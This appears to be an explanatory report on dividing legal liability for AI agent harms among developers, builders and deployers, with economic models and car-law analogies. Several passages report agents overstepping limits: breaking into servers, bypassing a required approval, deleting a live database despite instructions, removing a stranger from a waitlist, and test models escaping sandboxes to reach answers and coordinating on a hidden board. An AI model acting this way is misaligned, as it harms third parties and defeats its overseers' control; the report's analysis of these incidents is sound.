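# Who pays when an AI agent causes harm: dividing liability among model developers, agent builders and deployers

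## The parties, the harms and the basic rules of liability

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out on other computer systems with little human approval. Agents book appointments, buy goods, write and install code, and operate web browsers by clicking and typing. In most agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans the steps, and ordinary software tools carry them out. A chatbot's user can decide whether to act on bad advice, but an agent takes actions itself, so its mistakes can directly affect databases, payment cards and strangers.

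An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so the cost of its mistakes falls on a person or company, or stays with the victim. Usually several parties could be liable, because one firm trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. Liability rules determine when one party must pay for another's loss. Courts and legislatures developed these rules with drivers, employers and factories in mind, and how they divide the cost of harm caused by an agent is still largely unsettled.

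### Who stands behind an agent

One person can assemble an agent at home. According to PBS, people take a large language model, give it access to tools such as web search and write it a set of instructions. In commercial agents, different firms supply those parts, and documents use different names for these firms. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives a detailed list of the parties and sorts them by what each controls. The paper came out of a working group of more than twenty lawyers, scholars, officials and company staff that IMDA convened between March and May 2026. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, though members did not speak for their employers.

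| Party | What it does | What it controls | What it cannot control or see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the general-purpose model | Training data, training method, safety tests, built-in limits on what the model will do | How others adapt the model, what they connect it to, what they ask of it |
| Tool provider | Supplies the software through which the agent acts, such as a browser controller | How the tool works, who may use it and how often | When the agent will call on the tool, and for what purpose |
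| Agent builder | Joins model, tools, instructions and safeguards into an agent | Choice of tools, standing instructions, points at which a human must approve | How customers use the agent and rely on it, the quality of the data they feed it |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own business or public task | The agent's permissions (to read, write or delete), the task, staff oversight | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
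| User | Gives the agent its task | The request, the limits set in it, any approvals along the way | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Suffers harm without having a contract with anyone who made or used the agent | Almost nothing beyond its own security | The whole chain |

Six parties are enough for most disputes, but the working group's longest list has nine because it also separates out the platforms on which others build agents and the firms that supply or run the software that coordinates a long task.

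Control over an agent's basic behaviour and knowledge of its use are split between the model developer and the deployer. The model developer shapes how the model reasons and how well it follows instructions, but does not know whether a given copy is sorting holiday photos or paying invoices. The deployer knows what the agent is used for but cannot retrain the model. The agent builder, who sits between them, adds memory, tools and connections to outside systems, and the model developer will not have tested that particular combination.

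A model developer's control after release depends on how it releases the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet can cut off a customer who misuses it. Developers cannot do this with an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters they have published so that anyone can run and alter it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* poses a difficult case: a business builds an agent on an open model, a cloud company hosts it, and the agent harms another firm. The victim could plausibly blame the model developer, the business or the cloud company.

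A single firm may fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI train models and also sell coding agents that run on them, Claude Code and Codex, so each company is both model developer and agent builder in a dispute over its own agent. A bank that builds an agent for its own back office is both agent builder and deployer. This overlap helps victims because fewer firms can blame one another.

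### Alice's booking agent

IMDA's working group applied the law to a hypothetical case. The case is a hard test for any rule because nobody in it obviously behaves badly.

Company Y offers the public an AI personal assistant that operates a computer. Y built it using a model and a browser tool from other firms. Y's terms of use allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also warn that the assistant may take unexpected actions and leave the user responsible for whatever it does.

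Alice uses the assistant for her errands. She gives it a secure link to a document with her name, phone number and the details of a credit card that has a payment limit. Cloud provider Z hosts the document. With each new task, she also tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly said otherwise. She tells it, for example, to check with her before buying anything or opening sensitive data she has not already cleared.

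One day she asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, as Z's service agreement permits, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the document, although Z has taken the security measures standard in its industry. The intrusion causes further downtime and costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of the people whose personal data leaks later lose money to identity theft.

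In its written reasoning, the agent describes the break-in as a high-impact action on which it would normally have consulted Alice, but adds that she was asleep and the class might soon be full. This record is weaker evidence than its resemblance to an admission suggests, because a model generates its stated reasons the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match what drove its behaviour.

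Y is the agent builder and Alice is the user. The browser tool worked as intended, carrying out the clicks and keystrokes the model selected. The case has no deployer, meaning a business that uses the agent for its own ends. The group briefly considered treating Alice as the deployer because she set the agent's goals and limits, but decided against it. Z and the people whose data leaked are third parties, and all of them want compensation. Z fits the label a little less well because it hosts Alice's document and so may well have a contract with her, which the people whose data leaked presumably do not.

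### Real incidents in 2026

Agents sometimes work around missing approvals. A participant in the Singapore discussions described a coding agent that had fixed a bug but needed authorisation from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to install the fix without his approval.

The closest real case to Alice's came to light in Australia in August 2026 and also began with a fitness class. According to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian computer emergency response team, a technology professional asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude model through the agent platform OpenClaw, reserved places weeks further ahead than the gym's system was meant to allow. It then took another customer off a waiting list. ASD (2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted in a public warning that the user had not explicitly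 approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

Accounts differ on what the user had asked for at that point. According to AUSCERT, he asked whether the assistant could improve his place in the queue. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked it to move him up. The stranger lost only a place in a queue, but if the loss had been larger, a court would want to know which version is right, because a question gives much weaker grounds for blaming the user than an order does.

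PocketOS, a small software company, suffered more. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from the firm Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to its founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. A fourth firm, Railway, supplied the cloud service that held the data. The first victim was PocketOS, the deployer, which had chosen the agent and could read its suppliers' terms beforehand, whereas the people whose data leaked in Alice's case could do neither.

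The most serious break-ins of the year happened during testing, before any customer was involved. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not know whose model was responsible.

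Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, when they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers. They had also used accounts on four other services. A victim cannot sue a model developer it cannot identify, and as far as was publicly known, Hugging Face could not identify this one during those five days.

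OpenAI's July statement does not give the number of agents. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 that had found one another on a hidden message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI's later technical report bears directly on fault because it records that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call judged that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts.

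OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model entered the real systems of three outside organisations. None of the organisations had noticed. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic wrote that both firms had missed precautions that might have prevented the incidents. A wider search later brought the count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In its follow-up assessment, Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, with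 no coordination among agents.

In August, Meta confirmed a similar case that also involved Irregular (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The same month, Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) described unauthorised actions by agents in tests that Britain's AI Security Institute had run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The institute, a public body, ran the agents, and the developers only supplied the models.

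The testing incidents show that agents can harm strangers, and they have prompted bills in the US Congress, but they are a poor guide to ordinary disputes. In OpenAI's case, one company trained the model, built the agent and ran it, so there were hardly any separate parties to divide liability among. The models also ran without safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The gym and PocketOS cases look more like the disputes courts will hear.

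### The rules that decide who pays

A victim who has a contract looks first to a claim under it. Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. A wedding guest who gets food poisoning, for example, cannot sue under the couple's contract with the caterer. People outside the contract need a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Most of the argument about AI agents concerns which kind of tort claim these people should have.

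*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilt oil on the floor all morning has to pay a customer who slips on it, but one who mopped it up at once probably does not. The customer must show that the shopkeeper owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused her injury, and that this kind of injury was reasonably foreseeable.

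Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care. The old example from English law is a landowner whose reservoir bursts and floods the mine next door. Most forms of *product liability* are also strict, but they cover makers and sellers and require a defect. If a kettle with a faulty switch burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer pays, and the owner doesn't have to find out who in the factory made the mistake. *Vicarious liability* is one person's liability for another's wrong. A courier firm is liable for a driver who knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, however carefully the firm chose and trained the driver.

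Often more than one party is liable. Suppose two builders each leave part of a wall unsafe and it falls on a parked car. Under *joint and several liability*, the car's owner may collect the whole loss from either builder. The builder who pays can then seek *contribution*, also called recourse, to recover a share from the other. An *indemnity* shifts the cost by agreement instead. For example, a band that hires a hall might promise to cover any claim that the audience brings against the hall's owner. The promise binds only the band and the hall's owner, so an injured listener can still sue the owner, who bears the loss if the band can't pay.

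A party is *judgment-proof* when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe, like a driver with no insurance and no savings. A victim who wins in court against such a party collects little or nothing from it. Joint and several liability matters most in these cases, because it moves the risk that one defendant can't pay from the victim to the other defendants.

The type of loss also matters. *Pure economic loss* is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a road crew cuts a power cable and a café along the street loses an evening's takings, the café has suffered pure economic loss. Courts are more reluctant to award damages for this kind of loss than for physical injury. The identity-theft victims in Alice's case lost only money, so their loss is purely economic. Z's position is less clear, because it depends on whether a court would treat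 the disruption of its servers as damage to property.

A legislature can also reduce liability by creating a *safe harbour*, which frees a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a town might protect householders from claims over icy pavements if they spread grit by eight in the morning.

### What liability is for

The Singapore group agreed on what should guide a choice among these rules. Victims should receive enough money to restore them, as far as possible, to their position before the harm (compensation). The prospect of paying should discourage harmful conduct (deterrence). The burden should fall on those who took on an obligation or were at fault (fairness, which the paper calls accountability). The rules should also leave room for innovation. The group also wanted certainty for businesses, and worried that large suppliers could use their bargaining power to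 write terms that push the risk onto consumers.

In Alice's case these aims point to different parties. Compensation points to whoever has the money, quite possibly the model developer. Fairness points to whoever was careless, and the group accepted that perhaps nobody was. Deterrence points to whoever could have prevented the break-in at a reasonable cost, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that was the model developer or Y. Concern for innovation is a reason not to impose unlimited liability on any of them for harms that spread from one system to the next.

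Members found two difficulties. People could reasonably disagree about how to share the blame along the chain even if they knew every fact, and the facts are often out of reach because investigation costs too much or takes too long, or because the records are trade secrets. Most members still thought that existing law could deal with many cases, but they were less confident that an ordinary claimant could afford to prove one.

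## How a liability rule changes what each party spends on safety

The Singapore group wanted liability to discourage harmful conduct. Economists' standard model of this effect predicts what each firm will spend on safety under a given rule. It ranks rules by the total of what everyone spends on precautions and the expected cost of the accidents that still happen. It leaves out compensation and fairness, so a rule can rank well and still leave a blameless victim unpaid.

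### One firm choosing how careful to be

A single firm whose agent can harm strangers spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm H, so expected harm is p(x)H and the total cost to society is x + p(x)H. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x* for the level of care that minimizes this sum.

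Some invented monthly figures, for an agent that might cause a $20,000 accident:

| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Weekly review of the agent's actions | $500 | 4% | $800 | $1,300 |
| Daily review | $1,000 | 2% | $400 | $1,400 |

Weekly review is the best level. Daily review is safer, but the extra $500 prevents only $400 of expected harm.

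If the law imposes no liability, the firm spends nothing on precautions, because strangers bear the $2,000. Under strict liability, the firm pays for its precautions and for every accident, so it pays the total in the last column and chooses weekly review.

A negligence rule leads the firm to the same choice for a different reason. Suppose courts treat weekly review as reasonable care. By spending $500 on weekly review, the firm avoids $2,000 in expected damages, because it owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Daily review would cost another $500 and bring no legal benefit, so the firm reviews weekly and victims bear the remaining $800 in expected harm. John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that both rules produce x*, provided that courts set the standard of care at x*.

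Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also establish what the firm did and what it should have done. If the court can't observe a precaution, it can't include it in the standard of care, and the firm has no legal reason to take it. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much of a model developer's work is probably just as hard to observe. Outsiders will struggle to establish, for example, how hard its staff looked for a dangerous tendency before release. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to look, because it must pay for the harm however careful it was.

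Victims can also take precautions, as the cloud provider Z did in Alice's case by having the security measures standard in its industry. A victim who always receives full compensation has no financial reason to pay for such measures, so strict liability usually comes with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim loses the claim. In the economic model, this defence leads both sides to take the right amount of care.

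### How much the firm uses the agent

A firm also decides how often to run its agent, and strict liability and negligence affect that decision differently. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced the distinction between the level of care and the level of activity.

Suppose the firm in the table could run the agent in one more branch, where it would earn $900 a month. Under negligence, the firm spends $500 on weekly review, owes no damages and makes $400. But running the agent there also imposes $800 of expected harm on strangers, which brings the full cost to $1,300 and leaves society $400 worse off. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the whole $1,300, so it does not run the agent there.

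Let b(z) be the benefit from using the agent z times, with each extra use worth a little less than the last. Use should stop where the benefit of one more run equals its full cost, b′(z) = x* + p(x*)H. A strictly liable firm stops there. A firm under a negligence rule pays only x* per run, so it continues until b′(z) = x*, ignoring p(x*)H, the expected harm per run that reasonable care doesn't prevent. The choice of rule therefore matters little for activity if careful firms' agents rarely hurt anyone, but it matters a good deal if break-ins like the one in Alice's case can happen without anyone being careless.

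A court could in principle find a firm careless for using an agent too much, but it would need to know how much the firm used the agent and what each use was worth. Courts mostly consider only how carefully the defendant acted.

Courts also generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon, and nothing in the model supports that requirement. As agents become ordinary business tools, the requirement would make strict liability less available while the total harm from agents might be growing.

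One argument against strict liability is that some agents benefit people who never pay for them, so a firm that bears all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit will supply too little. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that makes the roads safer for everyone, and suggests keeping strict liability but having insurance schemes or public subsidies absorb some of the cost, so that victims don't have to. The argument is more persuasive for cars and medical tools than for an agent that books fitness classes.

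### The cheapest cost avoider

When several parties could have prevented an accident, a court or legislature might choose one to bear the loss. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 for choosing the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party able to avoid the accident at the lowest cost. This spares the government from calculating the right level of care, because the court assigns the loss to the party best placed to weigh the costs, and that party decides how much care to take.

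Shavell points out that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with one fixed precaution. In that case, only the party that can do so at lower cost should act. This is seldom true of AI agents, because each party's precautions remove only part of the risk. The model developer can make the model less inclined to work around a refusal, the agent builder can require human approval before a deletion, and the deployer can withhold access to the live database.

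"Cheapest" is ambiguous as well. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) breaks the phrase into six factors, including who can most cheaply reduce risk, who can most cheaply cut back the activity and who can best bear a risk. For an AI agent, these may well be different firms, because a developer can retrain the model but the deployer decides how many tasks to give the agent.

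*Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) describes an older industry with the same structure. The risk at a French gas power plant depends on how often the operator, EDF, checks the gas pressure and on how reliable a turbine the manufacturer, Alstom, has supplied. To give both companies the right incentive, the law has to make each take account of all the harm that its own choices add, but there is only one loss to divide between them.

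### Three firms and one loss

A party that bears a share s of the loss gets only that share of the benefit from preventing it. It will spend another dollar on precautions only if that dollar reduces expected harm by more than 1/s dollars. A party that bears half the loss, for example, will spend the dollar only if it prevents more than two dollars of expected harm.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing third parties a loss of $1,000,000 if nobody takes precautions, so 100 out of 1,000 such agents would cause the loss. The developer, the builder and the deployer can each take one precaution. The developer's would prevent 40 of those 100 accidents, the builder's a different 20 and the deployer's another 10. The remaining 30 would happen even if all three firms took their precautions.

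| Firm | Cost of precaution | Cut in probability | Fall in expected harm | Share of the loss at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $20,000 | 4 points | $40,000 | 1/2 |
| Agent builder | $15,000 | 2 points | $20,000 | 3/4 |
| Deployer | $5,000 | 1 point | $10,000 | 1/2 |

All three precautions are worth taking, since each prevents more harm than it costs. The rules produce these results:

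| Rule | Who takes care | Precautions | Expected harm | Total cost | Who bears the expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Victims |
| Strict liability, developer alone | Developer | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | Developer |
| Strict liability, builder alone | Builder | $15,000 | $80,000 | $95,000 | Builder |
| Strict liability, deployer alone | Deployer | $5,000 | $90,000 | $95,000 | Deployer |
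| Strict liability in equal thirds | Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | All three firms |
| Negligence duties on all three | All three | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | Victims |
| Strict liability on the developer, with recovery from careless others | All three | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | Developer |

If the law has to pick one firm, it should pick the developer, which brings the total down to $80,000. If "cheapest" meant the firm whose precaution costs the least, the law would pick the deployer, and the total would be $95,000.

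Splitting liability equally among the three parties prevents no more accidents than having no liability, though it looks fairer. The developer's precaution costs $20,000 and would save it $13,333, a third of the $40,000 reduction in expected harm. The builder would spend $15,000 to save $6,667, and the deployer $5,000 to save $3,333. None of them takes its precaution, but victims do get paid, unlike under no liability.

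Other splits do little better. The break-even shares in the first table add up to 1.75, so no division of a single loss can give all three firms a reason to take precautions. Any split that puts more than half the loss on the developer leads only the developer to take them. An even split between developer and deployer leaves both indifferent. The total would be $75,000 if both took care, but neither has a reason to.

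Joint and several liability doesn't solve this problem. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) considers two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. If both are strictly liable and can pay, each ends up paying its share of the damage no matter which one the victim sues first. Each firm dumps too much because it pays for only part of the extra damage it causes, and the other firm pays for the rest. The paper also describes a remedy from Miceli and Segerson, which charges each firm for all the damage it adds, but the charges then total more than the victim lost. In the agent example, charging each firm the full $1,000,000 would lead all three to take their precautions, but courts would collect $3,000,000 for a $1,000,000 loss.

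Negligence avoids the surplus because careful firms owe nothing, so a careless firm can face the entire loss. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) first made this point. Suppose in each case that the other two firms take care. A careless developer leaves the probability of harm at 7% and faces $70,000 in expected damages, which it could avoid for $20,000. A careless builder faces $50,000 and could avoid it for $15,000, and a careless deployer faces $40,000 and could avoid it for $5,000. Care would still be cheaper if courts charged each firm only for the extra harm its carelessness caused ($40,000, $20,000 and $10,000). All three firms therefore take care, at a total cost of $70,000. The firms spend $40,000 of this on care, and victims bear the other $30,000 in expected losses because no firm owes damages.

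The result depends on the careless firm paying for all the harm its carelessness adds. Kornhauser and Revesz show that it fails if only one firm is careless and the court charges it just a proportionate share, so that nobody pays the rest because the other firms were careful. A builder that owed only a third of the $20,000 its carelessness added would skip the precaution.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's enacted replacement for its AI Act, which covers certain discrimination claims over automated decisions and divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This needn't weaken incentives to take care, because a firm that took proper care has no fault and the careless one pays everything. It would weaken them if juries assigned some fault to careful firms anyway. The same paper cites a finding by Best and Donohue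 that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in places where a victim with 51% of the fault recovers nothing than in places without such a cut-off, which gives some reason to think that juries don't simply measure fault.

### Moving the last $30,000

The last row of the table combines the two approaches. The developer pays the victim after every accident, whether or not the developer was careless. If the builder or the deployer failed to take care, the developer recovers from that firm at least the extra loss the failure caused. The builder then faces at least $20,000 for skipping a $15,000 precaution, and the deployer at least $10,000 for skipping a $5,000 one, so both take care. The developer does too, because it expects to pay $70,000 if it does nothing and $50,000 if it takes care ($20,000 for the precaution and $30,000 for the accidents that remain). The total cost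 of precautions and accidents is again $70,000.

Safety spending is the same as under negligence duties alone, but the developer bears the $30,000 instead of the victims. In the example, this only changes who bears the loss. When firms can choose how much to use agents, it also reduces use, because the developer has to raise its prices to cover the expected harm and customers drop uses that aren't worth the higher price.

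How a developer charges for its model affects whether the developer's liability changes deployers' behavior. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper, fees per token, the unit of text that developers bill for, make the businesses use the model less, while a fixed subscription fee does not affect how much they use it. So a strictly liable developer that sells flat subscriptions would pass on the cost of accidents without giving a deployer any reason to run fewer risky tasks.

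Herbosch similarly proposes that people who never chose to deal with an agent should have claims against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer's liability would depend on how well it used the information it had, and the more the developer had told it, the higher the standard it would have to meet. That rising standard also gives the developer a reason to explain the agent's limits.

The whole $30,000 doesn't have to fall on one party, either. Carbonara and colleagues argue that sharing a loss weakens incentives in general, but needn't when the sharing applies only to accidents in which nobody was negligent. That holds in this example. Suppose the three firms split such losses equally, and a careless firm pays the full loss. A careful builder then expects to pay $25,000 (its precaution plus a $10,000 share), while a careless one expects to pay $50,000. The other two firms also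 do better by taking care. Splitting losses equally therefore doesn't reduce safety under this rule, although it prevented nothing when it applied to every accident.

### Where the assumptions fail

The $70,000 results assume that courts know the right level of care, that firms can pay, that victims can trace harms to the firms responsible, and that the firms don't bargain with one another. They also assume that the effects of the firms' precautions add up. In Tsoy's model, the precautions partly replace one another. When the provider does more safety training, its customers do less, although the overall level of safety doesn't fall. If one firm's precaution makes another's unnecessary, the case for putting the loss on a single firm gets stronger.

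Courts' mistakes about how much care is reasonable can raise or lower spending on safety. In the single-firm example, if courts required no care, the firm would take none. If they wrongly required daily review, the firm would comply, because $1,000 is less than the $1,300 it would pay for weekly review and the resulting accidents. The total cost of review and accidents would rise to $1,400. If courts required something costing $1,500, the firm would ignore the standard, return to weekly review and pay for the accidents, as it would under strict liability. Shavell finds that when firms can't predict the mistakes, they tend to take too much care, at least while the errors are modest, because a little extra caution greatly reduces the chance of being wrongly found liable. Courts have so little experience with agents that their early errors will be hard to predict. Strict liability avoids this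 problem, which is an advantage while nobody knows what counts as reasonable care for an agent.

Developers have less reason to take care when harm goes untraced, and this incentive fails sooner under strict liability than under negligence. If half of the accidents never lead to a claim, a strictly liable developer's precaution saves it $20,000, which is exactly what the precaution costs, so it would stop taking the precaution if any fewer accidents led to claims. Under negligence, a developer that skipped the precaution and owed the whole loss would still face $35,000 in expected damages, so it would keep taking the precaution until fewer than about two in seven accidents led to a claim. The effects are the same if courts refuse to award half of the loss because it is purely economic. None of the three organisations that Claude entered during Anthropic's tests had noticed, so harm can go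 untraced in practice. The textbook correction is to raise damages when a claim succeeds, so that if one harm in four comes to light, the firm pays four times the loss.

A victim may know which firms were involved but be unable to show whose carelessness caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies training data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, and notes how hard it is to prove what each contributed. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause. If nobody can tell which accidents a given precaution would have stopped, none of the three firms pays under that test. When only the builder is careless, the probability of an accident is 5% instead of 3%, so its carelessness accounts for two accidents in five. That is less than half, so the builder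 never pays. The deployer never pays either, because its carelessness accounts for at most one accident in four. Once those two stop taking care, the developer's carelessness accounts for four accidents in ten, so it also avoids liability. All three firms still have a legal duty, but the total cost is back at $100,000.

One solution Shavell discusses is to make a defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. The careless builder would owe 40% of each loss, or $20,000 in expectation, so it would take its $15,000 precaution. The court needs decent estimates of the probabilities to do this. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* draws instead on American law on cleaning up polluted land, and would make each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This spares the victim the hardest part of the proof. But if the shares are fixed in advance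 regardless of who was careless, the same arithmetic applies as with equal thirds.

The figures also leave out lawyers' fees. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. At that rate, paying victims $30,000 under strict liability with recovery would cost about another $30,000, wiping out the whole gain over having no liability. That ratio averages all kinds of lawsuit, and a $1,000,000 commercial claim may cost less per dollar paid to the victim. Negligence might not be cheaper in practice. It should produce fewer claims, but each takes more work because the parties have to argue about fault.

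A firm that can't pay the full loss will underspend on care, and this begins at a higher level of assets under strict liability than under negligence. In the example, a developer that bears all the liability stops taking care when its assets fall below $500,000 under strict liability, but only below about $286,000 under negligence. Bargaining generally helps, because firms that coordinated perfectly would take all three precautions even if each bore a third of the liability. But in Tsoy's model, the provider may still invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit to its customers.

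## Cars with human drivers: what the driver, the owner and the manufacturer each answer for

Drivers who injure people often can't pay for the harm, and over the past century courts and legislatures have worked out who else should. An accident may involve a driver who made a mistake, an owner who provided the car and a manufacturer that designed it. Each is liable on different grounds, and a victim can often claim against more than one.

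Suppose a man in New York borrows a friend's car, looks down at his phone and hits a cyclist, who suffers $300,000 in losses. The driver has $50,000 and no insurance of his own.

### The driver and the driver's employer

The driver is liable if he was negligent. Negligence is fairly easy to prove because traffic laws and decades of court decisions have settled most of what careful driving involves. There is no settled standard for how closely a person should watch an AI agent that is clicking through a website.

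If he was driving for work, his employer is vicariously liable as well. The employer usually pays first because it has the money. It can in principle recover the money from the driver, but employers seldom try. Because they usually bear the loss, employers have a reason to check driving records and to avoid schedules that drivers can keep only by speeding. An employer usually owes nothing if the employee had taken the van on a private trip.

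Negligence liability gives drivers a reason to drive carefully, but not to drive less. But the man in the example has only $50,000 to lose, so the other $250,000 in damages gives him no further financial reason to be careful. If nobody else is liable, the cyclist bears that $250,000 loss.

### Owners in American law

Traditionally, an American owner who lent out a car was not liable for the borrower's driving. Owners could still be liable for *negligent entrustment*, which means lending a car to someone they knew, or should have known, was likely to drive dangerously. The victim would have to prove that the owner had reason to expect trouble, for instance because the driver was drunk when he took the keys. An owner who pays can seek contribution from the driver. The doctrine gives owners a reason to check borrowers, but an owner with no grounds for suspicion owes nothing. It carries over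 to AI agents quite easily, since giving an agent access to a live database, knowing that it has ignored instructions before, is similar to lending a car to a drunk driver.

Some states added the *family-purpose doctrine*, which makes an owner who keeps a car for the household liable for a relative's negligent driving. *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), a law-review note, explains that the rules on employers and agents stayed the same in theory, but the special conditions of motoring called for applying them differently when a careless driver had no money and a parent owned the car. The parent pays and can then claim against the child, though that claim is rarely worth much. This gives parents a reason to supervise their children's driving, but also a reason to register the car in the child's name.

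New York went further by statute. Section 388 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law, *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*, makes every owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with the owner's express or implied permission, whether or not the trip was for the owner's business. The legislature passed the original version in 1924 to soften the traditional rule, according to the New York Appellate Digest.

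Under section 388, the cyclist can collect the whole $300,000 from the friend, who can then recover from the driver whatever the driver can pay. The owner's insurance must cover this liability, so in practice the insurer pays first, up to the policy limit. An owner is liable even after choosing a borrower carefully, but lending the car less often reduces the risk.

New York courts presume that a driver had the owner's permission, and the New York Appellate Digest (2015) describes a case in which an owner's uncontradicted denial was not enough to overcome that presumption. A deployer might make a similar denial when an agent goes beyond its instructions, but the agent's permissions and activity logs would usually give a court more evidence than the recollections of a driver and an owner.

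Florida reached a similar result through its courts. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court classed a motor vehicle on a public road as a dangerous instrumentality and held that an owner who entrusts it to someone else is liable for that person's negligence. Florida's legislature has since capped what private owners owe when they lend a car. The doctrine also covers golf carts, but extending it to software would be a much larger step. In a later case about a farm tractor, the court traced the danger of motor vehicles to their weight, speed and mechanism, whereas an agent that books fitness classes endangers other people's data and money.

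A more serious limitation of these American rules is that they make the owner answer for a driver's negligence, so they don't apply unless the driver was negligent. An agent can't be negligent in law, and in Alice's case perhaps no human was either. A legislature that copied section 388 for agents would have to decide whose negligence would trigger liability.

### Why American rental firms don't pay

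Owner liability was expensive for companies that rent out thousands of cars. Congress ended most of this liability in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, now codified as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. A firm that rents or leases vehicles as a business is no longer liable merely because it owns the car. It remains liable for its own negligence or crimes, such as handing the keys to a visibly drunk customer or skipping a brake repair. States may still require the firm to carry insurance.

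If the driver in the example had rented the car, the cyclist could probably recover little beyond that required insurance and the driver's $50,000. The rental firm has a reason to check licences and maintain its cars, but no reason to charge more in cities where its customers hurt more people, because it doesn't pay for those injuries.

Auto Rental News reports that the rental industry defended the law to a Senate subcommittee as a uniform national rule against liability without fault. A rental firm can't stop a customer from looking at a phone, but it does decide how many cars to rent out and at what price, and those decisions also affect the number of accidents. An attempt to repeal the law failed in 2010, when a House committee finished work on a vehicle safety bill without including it, according to Automotive Fleet (2010).

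### The German keeper

Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the *keeper* of a motor vehicle must pay if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property, even if the driver wasn't careless. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside, such as a natural disaster. If the driver had hit the cyclist because he fainted without warning, he would probably not be negligent, so in New York she would have no claim against him or the owner. In Germany the keeper would still owe her compensation.

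The driver is liable too, unless he shows that he was not at fault. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German text of the act, caps the keeper's liability without fault at €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property. A victim who can prove negligence may claim more under the civil code. If the victim was also careless, the court can reduce the award.

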